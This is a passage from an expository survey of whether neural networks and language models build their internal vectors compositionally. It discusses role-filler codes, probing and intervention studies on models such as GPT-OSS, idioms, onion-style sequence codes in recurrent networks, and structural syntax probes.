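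The two kinds of probe differed most in versions of the model tuned for a single task. In the top layers of a version tuned to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds, but speech sounds contributed almost nothing to the regression. Without the speaker's identity as a predictor, the regression explained almost none of the variation in those layers.

The method can also separate features that usually occur together. A probe for nouns, for example, might succeed just by recognising particular words. In the text model BERT, word meaning contributed more than grammar, but removing the grammar features raised the error even when the word-meaning features remained. Shen and colleagues caution that the results depend on which features they chose and in how much detail they described each one.

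The encoding probe has two further limits as a test of structure. First, the regression adds up a contribution from each feature, so if the features are a plain list of concepts, it cannot distinguish different orderings of them, just as the additive code cannot. Second, a large share of the variation may matter little to the network. Some coordinates in language models dominate comparisons between vectors but have little effect on behaviour.

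### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky, addresses both limits with a method called DISCOVER. It has three steps:

1. The researchers choose the fillers and roles for each input, such as the words of a sentence and their grammatical positions.
2. They fit a role-filler code to the network's vectors. This means finding a vector for each filler and each role, along with the matrix W and the constant b, that bring the code as close as possible to the activations.
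3. They compute the code's vectors for new inputs, put these into the network in place of its own, and count how often the final output is completely correct.

The simplest example is a small recurrent network that reverses a list of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One choice of roles gives each letter's position from both ends, so Q in the list Q M Z C is zero places from the left and three from the right. With these roles, the formula could replace the network's whole process for producing the vector, and the lowest accuracy across ten copies of the network was 99.98%. Positions counted from the right alone worked nearly as well, but positions counted from the left alone did poorly, as did giving every letter the same role.

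This success was not inevitable, because a role-filler code is quite rigid. If the roles are positions from the left, for instance, the vectors v must satisfy

v(Q M Z) − v(Q S) + v(V S) = v(V M Z),

and a network can easily violate such equations. Nor does the best code simply have the most roles. The researchers tested four kinds of network on three tasks that depend on the order of the letters. Positions from both ends had an average accuracy of at least 97% in all twelve cases. Defining a letter's role by its two neighbours, which gives 729 roles instead of 21, was less accurate in every one of them.

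The same kinds of network were easier to approximate without positions when the task was to put the letters in alphabetical order, since the original order doesn't matter for that task. A code that gave every letter the same role then worked reasonably well. So the structure of a network's vehicles depends partly on the task the network has learned.

### Seven language models

A transformer has a vector for each token, so it is less obvious which vector represents the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop because it comes after all the words and earlier studies had found sentence-level information there. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, then gave the network vectors from the formula instead.

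The test covered five layers in each of seven language models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. For simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect with both the model's own vectors and the formula's, and the formula used only the roles subject, verb and object. For lists of three to five nouns, the formula's vectors gave about the same accuracy as the model's own when the roles were each noun's positions counted from both ends of the list.

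With more complicated sentences, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on syntax. The researchers suspected that this was because they had trained the networks to output the words in order, so they trained new ones to output a syntactic analysis instead. Word order still fitted best. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to be built from parts, but these are mainly words in numbered positions rather than parts of the proposition, such as its subject and object.

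The reconstructing network got 71% of complex sentences right from the middle-layer vectors of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 96% right from the formula's vectors. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model's vectors follow the code imperfectly and that the formula's are a cleaner version of the same pattern. This is plausible, since they trained the reconstructing network only on the model's own vectors. But the formula starts from a correct list of the words and their positions, and the model may have lost some of that information by the time it reaches the full stop. They also note that a successful fit does not show that the model represents everything in the code.

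*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) measured how much of the variation in models' vectors such a code accounts for, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The code accounted for over 90% of the variation in models trained to produce sentence embeddings, but for language models the paper reports only that the figure was over 60%. The sentences differ in just three words, so all the variation in the vector at the full stop must depend on those words. Unless the fit was poor, the variation the code misses reflects particular combinations of words, such as something about actors seeing chefs that the words do not contribute separately.

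Zhang and McCoy also found small recurrent networks in which encoding worked better than linear decoding. Linear probes could not reliably recover the numbers at some positions in a list, but replacing the vectors with a role-filler code barely reduced accuracy. The logarithm of a Gödel numeral is also easy to predict from the words but does not allow linear unbinding.

### Letting the language model do the reading

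McCoy and colleagues had reconstructed the sentences with their own decoder. To test whether a language model could use the formula's vectors, they gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They kept the model's own vectors for the instructions and examples, which were the same in every prompt for a task. From the point where the prompts began to differ, they replaced every input token's vector at all 25 layers with the formula's vectors and let the model answer.

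With the best roles, average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the unaltered model's, with the largest drop in arithmetic. The model was least accurate on syllogisms, at 76% before any replacement, and accuracy with the formula was close to that.

The formula needed a fairly elaborate code to do this. It treated each token's vector as a combination of that token and all the earlier ones, and each role recorded two positions. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "helped" included "spy" in a role that meant "subject noun, within the vector for the verb". The code used between 185 and 3,771 roles, depending on the task. Codes in which each vector represented only its own token were less accurate, which suggests that GPT-OSS relies on information about several words at each position.

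The formula also predicts how to change one part of a vector. Replacing cats with birds as the subject means subtracting W(cats ⊗ subject) and adding W(birds ⊗ subject). This can change every coordinate, so the method does not assume that any coordinate belongs to the subject alone. The researchers made the edit in GPT-OSS at every position whose vector should contain the pair. They tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model's output changed as predicted in 90.3% of cases on average. The table gives some of the results.

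| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a sum, such as 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Change which function a Python program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Changing a word usually worked almost as well when only the vector at that word was edited. Moving a word to a new position worked much less well unless the later vectors were edited too. In GPT-OSS, then, a word's identity is represented mostly at that word, but its place in the structure is spread over several tokens.

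Roles based on word order alone had also given fairly accurate replacements in the sentence tasks, so some of these edits might have changed only the order of the words. The researchers tested this with pairs of sentences such as:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but the moves differ grammatically because the librarian is the object in one sentence and part of a phrase attached to the object in the other. If GPT-OSS used only word order, the edit for one sentence should also have worked on the other. When the task was to rewrite sentences like these in the present tense, each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. The results were less clear for sentences with relative clauses.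 In one set, the mismatched edits worked 39% and 61% of the time, so word order probably has some influence.

### Leaving some pairs out

All of these results are compatible with a network that has an unrelated vector for every word-position pair. If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, a role-filler code can reproduce such a network's representations, with W serving as a list of pair vectors. The edits would also work, because one can subtract the vector for cats-as-subject and add the one for birds-as-subject even if these vectors are unrelated to those for cats and birds as objects.

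McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when they fitted the code. In the experiments with letters, for example, they used no lists with C in third place. The code could still learn a vector for C from lists with C in other places, and a vector for the third position from lists with other letters there. If the network combines letters and positions by a general rule, the product of these two vectors should give the right contribution for C in third place. If the network has an unrelated vector for each pair, that contribution can't be worked out from the other lists.

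The baseline assumes that the code places all the familiar letter-position pairs correctly and arranges the remaining letters at random. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the unfamiliar pairs are A first, C third and D fourth. Once M, Q and W are placed, the other three letters can be arranged in six ways, so a random arrangement is right one time in six. With n unfamiliar pairs, the chance is 1/n!, which is a half for two pairs and about 4% for four. With one pair it is 100%, because only one place is left, so the test is informative only with two or more.

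DISCOVER was tested on two artificial networks whose codes the researchers had chosen. One used a role-filler code with random vectors, and the other used a separate random vector for each role-filler pair. DISCOVER fitted both networks well when it had seen all the pairs. On unseen pairs, it remained accurate for the role-filler network but failed completely for the other.

In the trained networks, most results were well above the baseline. This was true of the full-stop vectors in all seven language models, apart from some first layers, and of GPT-OSS in five of its six tasks. There were two exceptions:

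- One of the twelve combinations of network and letter task failed, a standard transformer that interleaved letters from the two ends of a list.
- GPT-OSS failed in arithmetic. In a preliminary test with two unseen pairs, the code was right 43% of the time, compared with a baseline of 50%.

The failure in arithmetic is informative because the edits to numbers had been among the most accurate. Those edits used pairs that the researchers had included when fitting the code, so they could succeed without a general rule. But the failure does not prove that GPT-OSS has a separate vector for every number in every position. McCoy and colleagues note that noise could also push a result below the baseline, and the vectors might follow a rule that this code cannot express.

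Success also depended on how they fitted the code. For the language models, they added a penalty that favored filler and role vectors that left some dimensions unused. In preliminary tests on three of the models, accuracy on unseen pairs was between 86% and 90% with the penalty and 0% without it. The penalty contains no information about the unseen pairs, so the regularity still has to come from the network. But without the penalty, a researcher could have found a code that fitted all the familiar pairs and wrongly concluded that the network had no general rule.

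### What the fitted code leaves open

The tests for unseen pairs used narrow sets of inputs, and in most of them every sentence followed the same template, such as "The NOUN VERBED the NOUN, and the NOUN VERBED the NOUN". The researchers did this on purpose, because if a noun could occupy the same position in the sentence under two grammatical roles, the code might learn about a missing pair indirectly. But with a fixed template, the second word is always the subject, so the test cannot distinguish a rule for subjects from a rule for second words.

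The researchers also chose the roles by hand, using what they knew about each task. In 2020, Soulos and colleagues had used a version of the method that found its own roles, but no one has yet tried it on anything as varied as ordinary text. Even a good fit does not identify a unique code. A code that records positions from both ends will also fit a network that records them only from the left, since the extra information can go unused. The formula can also imitate several other ways of binding fillers to roles, including the entry-by-entry multiplication in the hyperdimensional probe.

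McCoy and colleagues conclude that neural networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network either implements symbols or fails to explain systematic thought, and this conclusion would place neural networks between those two options. Part of their evidence is that edits to GPT-OSS worked only 90.3% of the time, whereas edits to an exact symbol system should always work. But some of the failures may be due to errors in the fitted code, so the figure does not measure how closely the network itself follows a symbolic rule.

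### Reading an Othello board with shared parts

DISCOVER fits a structured code to the activations. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) gave this kind of structure to a decoder in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They studied the Othello model from the first section, whose activation vectors have 512 numbers. Each of the 64 squares on the board can be empty, "mine" or "yours", so ordinary linear probes need 192 directions. These probes read the board with 99% accuracy.

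The new probe has one vector for each square and one for each of the three states. A linear map M turns the activation vector into a table of numbers B, and the score for state c on square s is

rₛᵀ B f_c,

where rₛ is the vector for the square and f_c the vector for the state. The same three state vectors serve all 64 squares. With 52 coordinates for squares and two for states, this factorised probe also reached 99%, using 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, or about 57.5% as many.

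The saving is partly due to redundancy in the ordinary probes. Adding the same amount to the scores for all three states does not affect the prediction, so two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters in total, are enough. The factorised probe has 86% as many parameters.

A factorised probe can also be equivalent to a set of separate probes. If the square vectors have 64 coordinates, each square can have its own axis. Its vector then selects one row of B, whose two numbers apply only to that square. Any set of separate probes for the 64 squares can be written this way, and the full-size probe that Lee and colleagues trained recovered almost exactly the same directions as the ordinary probes. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence of shared parts. With 52 coordinates, the squares have to share some dimensions, so the smaller probe is a more serious test.

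They compared the smaller probe with a general method for compressing the 192 directions, which does not distinguish squares from states. With the same number of parameters, the compressed probes were only 85% accurate, and they needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. This suggests that the division into squares and states is efficient. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because at equal size the factorised probe reads 104 numbers from the activations and the compressed probes read only 80. The researchers also trained the factorised probe for accuracy at its final size, but made the compressed probes by shrinking trained ones.

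Their control experiment is a stronger reason for caution. They gave every combination of a square and a state its own random vector, and represented a board as the sum of its 64 vectors. This artificial code has no separate parts for squares and states, yet a factorised probe trained on it also reached 99% accuracy. We would therefore expect high accuracy whether or not the network builds its vectors from such parts.

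The learned square vectors provide better evidence of structure in the network. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the artificial code. So the activations partly reflect the layout of the board. But this is a regularity in how squares relate to one another, and a network could have it without using the same vector for "mine" on every square.

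Interventions did not settle the matter either, because edits based on both kinds of probe changed the model's predicted moves with almost no errors, even when they altered several squares at once. Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear directions can be factorised, but explicitly decline to claim that the model itself represents the board this way. A more decisive experiment, like the one with unseen pairs, would be to train the probe without any boards where a certain square is "mine", then test whether that state can be decoded from the vectors for the square and for "mine".

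### Regular vectors and unfamiliar combinations

Neural networks have a long record of failing on new combinations, though one might expect a network to handle them well if its vectors follow a general rule. In 2020, Kim and Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. When "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in the training sentences, the networks often made mistakes on sentences where it was an object.

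McCoy and colleagues explain how this is possible with a thought experiment about word2vec, an older system that learns one vector for each word. In its best-known example, the vector for king minus the vector for man plus the vector for woman is close to the vector for queen. With made-up numbers, we might have

man (0, 0), woman (0, 1), king (3, 0), queen (3, 1).

In these vectors, being royal adds 3 to the first coordinate and being female adds 1 to the second. Word2vec does not use this rule to produce them. It looks each word up in a table, and training adjusts the entries one by one until they happen to form the pattern. If "queen" never occurred in the training text, its entry would keep its arbitrary initial value, perhaps (−2, 5). The other three vectors would still follow the rule, and a person could use it to work out where "queen" should be, but word2vec has no mechanism for applying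 it.

The same distinction applies to the test with unseen pairs. McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the code they were fitting, while the network had trained without that restriction. Their results show that the network's learned vectors form a regular pattern, but not that the network would extend the pattern to a pair it had never encountered. Van Gelder's definition of functional compositionality requires a general process for building the whole from its parts, and a lookup table does not provide one, even if its entries follow a regular pattern.

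Networks can also start with perfectly regular vectors and fail to use that regularity. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained networks to draw a single bright spot at a given position. The input vectors were regular because separate units encoded the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The training images included every horizontal and every vertical coordinate, but no spots in a square region in the middle.

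When the input specified a spot in that region, the networks usually drew several spots in the wrong places. They seemed to blend training images that had the right horizontal coordinate with images that had the right vertical one. The two coordinates also became less separate from layer to layer. Liang and colleagues got much better results by changing the architecture or the training images so that the network had to draw each coordinate separately in the space of the image. Their experiment suggests that compositional vectors are useful for new combinations only if the later layers also process the parts separately.

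This is consistent with the finding of Uselis and colleagues that probes handle unseen combinations better in vision models with more additive embeddings. In their experiments, the combinations were new to the probe, but the vision model still had to produce suitable vectors for them. If it had treated some combinations as word2vec would treat the missing queen, the probes would have had no regular pattern to use. A decoder that had learned the rule from man, woman and king would predict queen at (3, 1), and it would misclassify queen's vector at (−2, 5) as female but not royal.

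## Cases where content and vehicle differ in structure

If asked what year the director of the film *Cape Fear* was born, most people would think first of Martin Scorsese and then of 1942. The thought of Scorsese matches the phrase "the director of the film *Cape Fear*". A language model may be able to name the director and give Scorsese's birth year when asked for each separately, yet answer the combined question without representing Scorsese.

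### Questions with a middle step

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave language models 18 tasks that people would do in two steps. In one task, the input was a film and the answer was its director's year of birth. In another, the input was an English word and the answer was the Spanish word for its opposite, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input but did not describe the steps.

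Models often failed these tasks even when they could do each step separately. Llama 3 3B failed on 20% to 100% of such inputs, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest.

To see what happened when a model succeeded, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens. A language model ends its computation by multiplying its last vector by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers. If "authentic" gets a high score partway through, the vector there probably carries that concept. The researchers recorded one divided by the token's rank, so first place counts as 1 and hundredth as 0.01.

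In the antonym task, the English antonym became visible before the Spanish answer. In the film task, the director never became visible, although the model gave the right year. The pattern differed even between very similar tasks, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling the result versus adding 100 and doubling.

Most individual examples were also clear-cut, with the highest value for a middle step either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of them. Nearly all the antonym examples reached at least 0.5, while nearly all the film examples stayed below 0.1. A task's accuracy was only weakly related to whether the middle step was visible (r² = 0.22), so the model seems able to succeed either way.

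Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model skips the intermediate result if adding one fixed vector takes every input roughly to its answer. Suppose the first step adds (2, 1) and the second adds (0, 3), so an input at (1, 0) goes to (3, 1) and then to (3, 4). A network that adds (2, 4) all at once gets the same answer for every input, but it takes (1, 0) to (3, 4) without producing (3, 1).

For each task, a translation was fitted on 100 examples and tested on how well it predicted the answers to the remaining examples. Across the 12 tasks with enough correct examples, the sign of a middle step was weaker when the translation fitted better, with an r² of 0.65. The average r² over five models was 0.66.

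This is a strong correlation for so few tasks, but the measure of fit can be misleading. A fitted translation predicts the average answer vector plus the difference between the input vector and the average input vector. If all the answers have similar vectors, as years of birth probably do, the fit can look good even when the input vector gives little indication of the right year.

### Whether the director is absent or only hidden

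The logit lens can find a concept only in the directions that the model uses to produce words. Khandelwal and Pavlick also identified each concept by its first token, so for Martin Scorsese they were looking for "Martin". A vector could represent Scorsese well enough for the model to produce his birth year, 1942, without giving "Martin" a high score. Antonyms are less of a problem because many of them are single tokens. The difference in results between the two tasks may therefore partly reflect how well the method suits each one.

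As a check, the researchers used a second decoder, the token identity patchscope, which inserts a vector into a separate run of the model on a prompt where each of a series of random tokens appears twice. If the model continues the pattern, it repeats whatever the inserted vector stands for. This decoder uses the model's own later layers, so it can read some formats that the logit lens cannot. It gave broadly similar results, although the correlation with the fit of the translations fell to an r² of 0.30. Like the logit lens, it looks for a single token, so the difficulty with names remains.

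The researchers then intervened on the activations. Suppose the model is finding the Spanish word for the opposite of "bogus" in one run, and the German word for the opposite of "philosophical" ("practical") in another. If a vector from the German run carries the concept *practical*, copying it into the Spanish run should make the model more likely to answer with the Spanish word for "practical". On average, these interventions lowered the original answer's score by 0.95 and raised the expected Spanish word's score by 0.20. They also raised the German word's score by 0.24, so the copied vector carried more than the antonym. The effects were smaller for other tasks, and generally weaker in runs where the middle step had not been visible.

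These interventions provide good evidence that visible middle steps can affect the answer, but much less evidence about invisible ones, because the copied vectors always came from runs in which the middle step was visible. The method also needs two tasks with the same first step. This excluded the film task, since no other task on the list starts by going from a film to its director. A probe trained to recognise directors could search more widely, though it might only learn who directed which film.

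Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that current methods decode "some, but not all" of the relevant structure, so their results do not establish that the director is absent, though he may be. If he is absent, it is wrong to assume that every concept in a composite content has its own part in the vehicle. A decoder could still read 1942 from the activations, just as a readout can decode red from the one-axis code, but a decoder for directors would correctly find nothing.

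One could also deny that there is a mismatch. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model's basic operations may be whatever relations it has learned to represent well. The relation between a film and its director's year of birth could be one of these, in which case the two steps exist only in our description of the task. However, they only examined inputs for which the model could also do each step separately. The model could name the director of *Cape Fear* when asked, so it had the concept available even if it did not use it here.

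### Phrases that do not mean what their words mean

With idioms, the vehicle can have parts that the content lacks. The phrase "kick the bucket" means "die", and no part of that meaning corresponds to "kick" or "bucket", but a network may still build its vector for the phrase from the vectors for its words.

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, tested how far four language models, including BERT and GPT-2, build their vectors this way. They split each of 823,000 phrases in two according to its grammar and tried to predict the vector for the whole from the vectors for the two parts. The formula that worked best in most cases was

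phrase = α₁ × left part + α₂ × right part + β,

where α₁ and α₂ are numbers, β is a constant vector, and all three are the same for every phrase. In one version for BERT, the vector for "green eggs and ham" was 12 times the vector for "green eggs" plus 20 times the vector for "and ham" plus β. The predictions were close, but even unrelated phrases have similar vectors in these models. Liu and Neubig therefore also measured how much closer each prediction was to the right phrase than to a random one.

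They then matched idioms, such as "sail under false colors", with ordinary phrases of similar frequency and the same grammatical pattern, such as "distribute among poor parishioners". Three people rated about a thousand phrases on how much of each phrase's meaning came from its parts. If the models' vectors reflected the phrases' meanings, the formula should have worked less well for phrases with low ratings.

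People's ratings of how compositional a phrase is correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the formula. The highest rank correlation was 0.19, for a version of RoBERTa, and several were close to zero. In pairs of an idiom and an ordinary phrase that people had rated as more compositional, the best model's vectors picked out the idiom about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also did no better than chance, or slightly worse, at identifying which part of a phrase contributed more to its meaning. For example, people think of a noble gas mainly as a gas, but RoBERTa's vector for the phrase was closer to "noble".

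*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on newer embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. The test used nearly 9,000 compound words, from transparent ones like "bookstore" to less obvious ones like "dumbbell". Adding the vectors for the two parts predicted the vector for the compound with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, and a fitted linear formula reached 0.87. The sum matched the compound better when people found the compound's meaning easier to predict, but the correlations were only 0.22 to 0.28. For BERT, the correlation was slightly negative.

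The newer models' vectors therefore seem to reflect meaning somewhat better, although compounds are an easier test than idioms. Nagar and colleagues invented 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough", which cannot have an established meaning. With Mistral's vectors, the sum reached an average similarity of 0.86 for these and 0.85 for real compounds, a smaller difference than one would expect.

A vector can be close to the sum of its parts and still carry an idiomatic meaning. Suppose a network represents "kick" as (1, 0, 0), "bucket" as (0, 1, 0) and "kick the bucket" as (1, 1, 0.3), where the third coordinate encodes dying. Ignoring "the", the sum of the parts is (1, 1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the idiom's vector, so the phrase looks almost perfectly compositional. But the linear readout h₃ − 0.15 is positive only for the idiom's vector, so it detects that the phrase is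 about dying. Similarity scores can therefore correlate poorly with human ratings of compositionality even when the model represents idiomatic meanings correctly.

Experiments on a current language model support this view. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Words like "old" or "sick" fit the figurative meaning, and words like "angry" fit the literal one. For 245 idioms, they compared the total probability of 20 figurative continuations with that of 20 literal ones.

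Replacing the second-layer attention module's output at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the sentences lowered the probability of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. The same intervention had almost no effect in layers after the first few. Copying activations from the idiom into the matching literal sentence, "He would kick the container because he was so", made the figurative continuations more likely by 0.17 on average when the activations came from the early MLPs and 20 selected attention heads. Copying from random components made almost no difference.

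Oh and colleagues found that the model kept the idiom's literal meaning as well as its figurative one. They traced the figurative meaning mainly through the word "because" and the literal meaning mainly along a direct route from the idiom to the end of the sentence. They suggest that the early layers compress the idiom into a single figurative representation. That would explain the results, but the experiments measured effects on the next word and did not examine whether the figurative representation has parts. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) found attention heads that are active for many idioms, so some of the processing is probably general even though the model has to learn each idiom's meaning separately.

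With idioms, the vehicle has parts that linear methods can find, but those parts do not match the parts of the intended content. Given "kick the bucket", a decoder that looked only for the concepts behind the individual words would detect the concept of a bucket but not the concept of death.

### Sequences stored by size

In other networks, the parts of the vehicle match the parts of the content, but a linear readout cannot separate them. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them in order. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single vector, so that vector must hold the whole sequence when the repetition starts. All the networks learned the task, repeating between 95% and 100% of sequences without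 error.

In the smallest networks, each symbol had the same direction wherever it occurred, and its position determined how strongly the network added it to the vector. The researchers call this an onion representation, because one can decode it by peeling off a layer at a time. For a small example, let the vector have only one coordinate, with cats = 1 and dogs = −1. The first word counts fully, the second is multiplied by 0.4 and the third by 0.4² = 0.16. The sequence "cats, dogs, cats" then becomes

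1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76.

To decode it:

1. The number 0.76 is positive, so the first word is cats. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24.
2. This is negative, so the second word is dogs. Subtracting −0.4 leaves 0.16.
3. This is positive, so the third word is cats.

The procedure works for every sequence because the later words combined never outweigh the current one. The trained networks do something similar. After producing a symbol, a network receives it as its next input and can remove it from the vector, leaving the following symbol as the strongest.

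A linear readout can identify the first word but not the second. The four sequences of two words have the values

cats, cats: 1.4

cats, dogs: 0.6

dogs, cats: −0.6

dogs, dogs: −1.4.

The second word alternates down the list, but a linear readout can change sign only once, so it cannot decode the second word. More coordinates would not help. Suppose a readout's weights give cats a score of A and dogs a score of B. The readout must score "dogs, cats" above "dogs, dogs", so A must be larger than B. It must also score "dogs, cats" above "cats, dogs", so B + 0.4A must be larger than A + 0.4B. This requires B to be larger than A, which contradicts the first requirement.

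The onion code is a role-filler code whose roles are the scalars 1, 0.4 and 0.16. These roles, like those in the logarithm of a Gödel numeral, are not linearly independent, so Smolensky's linear unbinding is impossible. The code is still functionally compositional, because one general rule builds the vector and another recovers its parts.

Csordás and colleagues tested networks of several sizes in two ways. They edited the vector to replace one or more symbols and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. They also trained probes to read the sequence from the vector. Each method had a linear version, which assumed a separate linear subspace for every position, and an onion version, which assumed an onion code. The linear edit was a harder test because it replaced about half of the symbols at once, chosen at random, while the onion edit replaced only one. But a linear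 edit of one symbol at a time, which assumed a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, also reached only 1% accuracy in the networks with 64 coordinates.

| Size of vector | Linear edit | Onion edit | Linear probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 87% | 1% | 97% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% | 31% | 100% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% | 99% | 100% |

In the networks with 64 coordinates, a neural network probe that tried to read all the positions at once reached only 4%, even though it could draw curved boundaries. The successful probe identified and removed one symbol at a time, as in the example. So the presupposition of linearity fails for these networks. The vehicle has parts that match the symbols in the sequence, but the positions do not have separate subspaces.

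The larger networks did have separate subspaces, and the onion edits worked on them too. A successful onion edit is therefore not enough to establish an onion code, and the evidence must also show that the linear methods fail. Csordás and colleagues think the onion edits work on large networks because those networks also let in less and less of the input as they process it, an effect that a change of scale can imitate.

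The small networks probably use the onion code because it takes less space. With 30 symbols and about nine positions, a separate direction for each pair would require about 300 directions in a 64-dimensional space, while the onion code needs only 30. But lack of space was not the only cause. In networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, and so could not peel off symbols in this way, a linear probe decoded the sequence with 89% accuracy.

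It is unclear whether the onion code matters for large language models. The code suits tasks that use the items in order, but would be a poor way to store facts that a model may need in any order. Csordás and colleagues point out that language models also have to fit many features into vectors of limited size, but they did not test any transformers.

Lee and colleagues survey other nonlinear formats, including the circular arrangement of the days of the week that studies found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A circle is less of an obstacle to decoding. No single direction runs through the days in order, but a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a linear readout can still detect Tuesday.

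### Syntax trees

Grammatical structure is a less clear case. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "cats chase dogs", both nouns link to the verb, so cats and chase are one step apart and cats and dogs are two steps apart. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, which learns a matrix B that maps every word's vector into a new space. Training makes the distance between two words there,

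D = |Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ|,

as close as possible to the number of steps between them in the tree. To recover the tree, one joins up all the words with the shortest possible links.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, saw no reason why a network should store syntax in a form that suits a linear map. They kept the matrix but replaced D with

√(2 − 2 exp(−D²/2σ²)),

where σ sets the scale. This adds no trained weights, so the new probe is not simply a larger model. They tested it on a multilingual version of BERT in six languages, and it recovered more of the links in all of them. The figure rose from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the design and again found it more effective than the linear probe for BERT.

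White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. They point out that the new formula resembles the one BERT's attention modules use to decide which words to combine, so this format might be easy for the network to use.

The formula suggests a different explanation. With σ = 1, it turns distances of 1, 2 and 3 into 0.89, 1.32 and 1.41, compressing larger distances but preserving their order. The recovered tree depends only on that order, so for any given matrix B, the linear and nonlinear distances produce the same tree. The nonlinear probe must have done better because training led it to a better matrix, and using that matrix with ordinary distances would recover the same links.

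Training probably found a better matrix because the nonlinear formula levels off, so getting large distances right matters little and training can focus on neighbouring words. White and colleagues give this as a possible reason why the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which counts all pairs of words, rose in three of the languages and fell in the other three. The results show that matching every distance exactly is not the best way to find the links in the tree. They do not show that the links are like the second symbol in the onion code, which a linear map cannot recover.

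Later work has continued to use linear maps. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extended the structural probe to types of grammatical relation. Diego-Simón and colleagues later used the resulting polar probe for relations between entities. The 2024 paper assumes that ordinary flat space is best for reading trees, and mentions curved, hyperbolic spaces as an alternative.

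## Whether the decoded structure belongs to the network or to the decoder

If a decoder receives an activation vector and prints "The cats chase the dogs," the output has a subject, a verb and an object, but so would any other sentence it printed, even if the vector held only a line number. With the plain additive code, a decoder that always produces full sentences would have to guess which animal does the chasing, and a wrong guess would read as fluently as a right one. To show that the network itself combines the concepts, researchers need evidence about what the network does with them.

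### Information, use and error

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for activations to represent a property of the input, relative to some task:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. A probe that predicts the property well on held-out inputs shows this.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
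- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can get the property wrong, so that an error in them could explain an error in the output.

Testing whether the network uses a property requires an edit that removes information about that property and leaves everything else alone. Researchers seldom know how the later layers read this information, so Harding treats successful probes as stand-ins for those layers, as long as the probes are plausible ones (small and linear, for example). The edit should make all of these probes less certain about the property, but hardly change the results of probes for other properties. If the network uses the property, its output should then get worse in a predictable way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time. After an edit that removes information about whether the subject is singular, it should divide its probability between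 "is" and "are". If it switched to "was", that would not be evidence that it had used the subject's number.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb, and edits the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, this supports the researcher's explanation.

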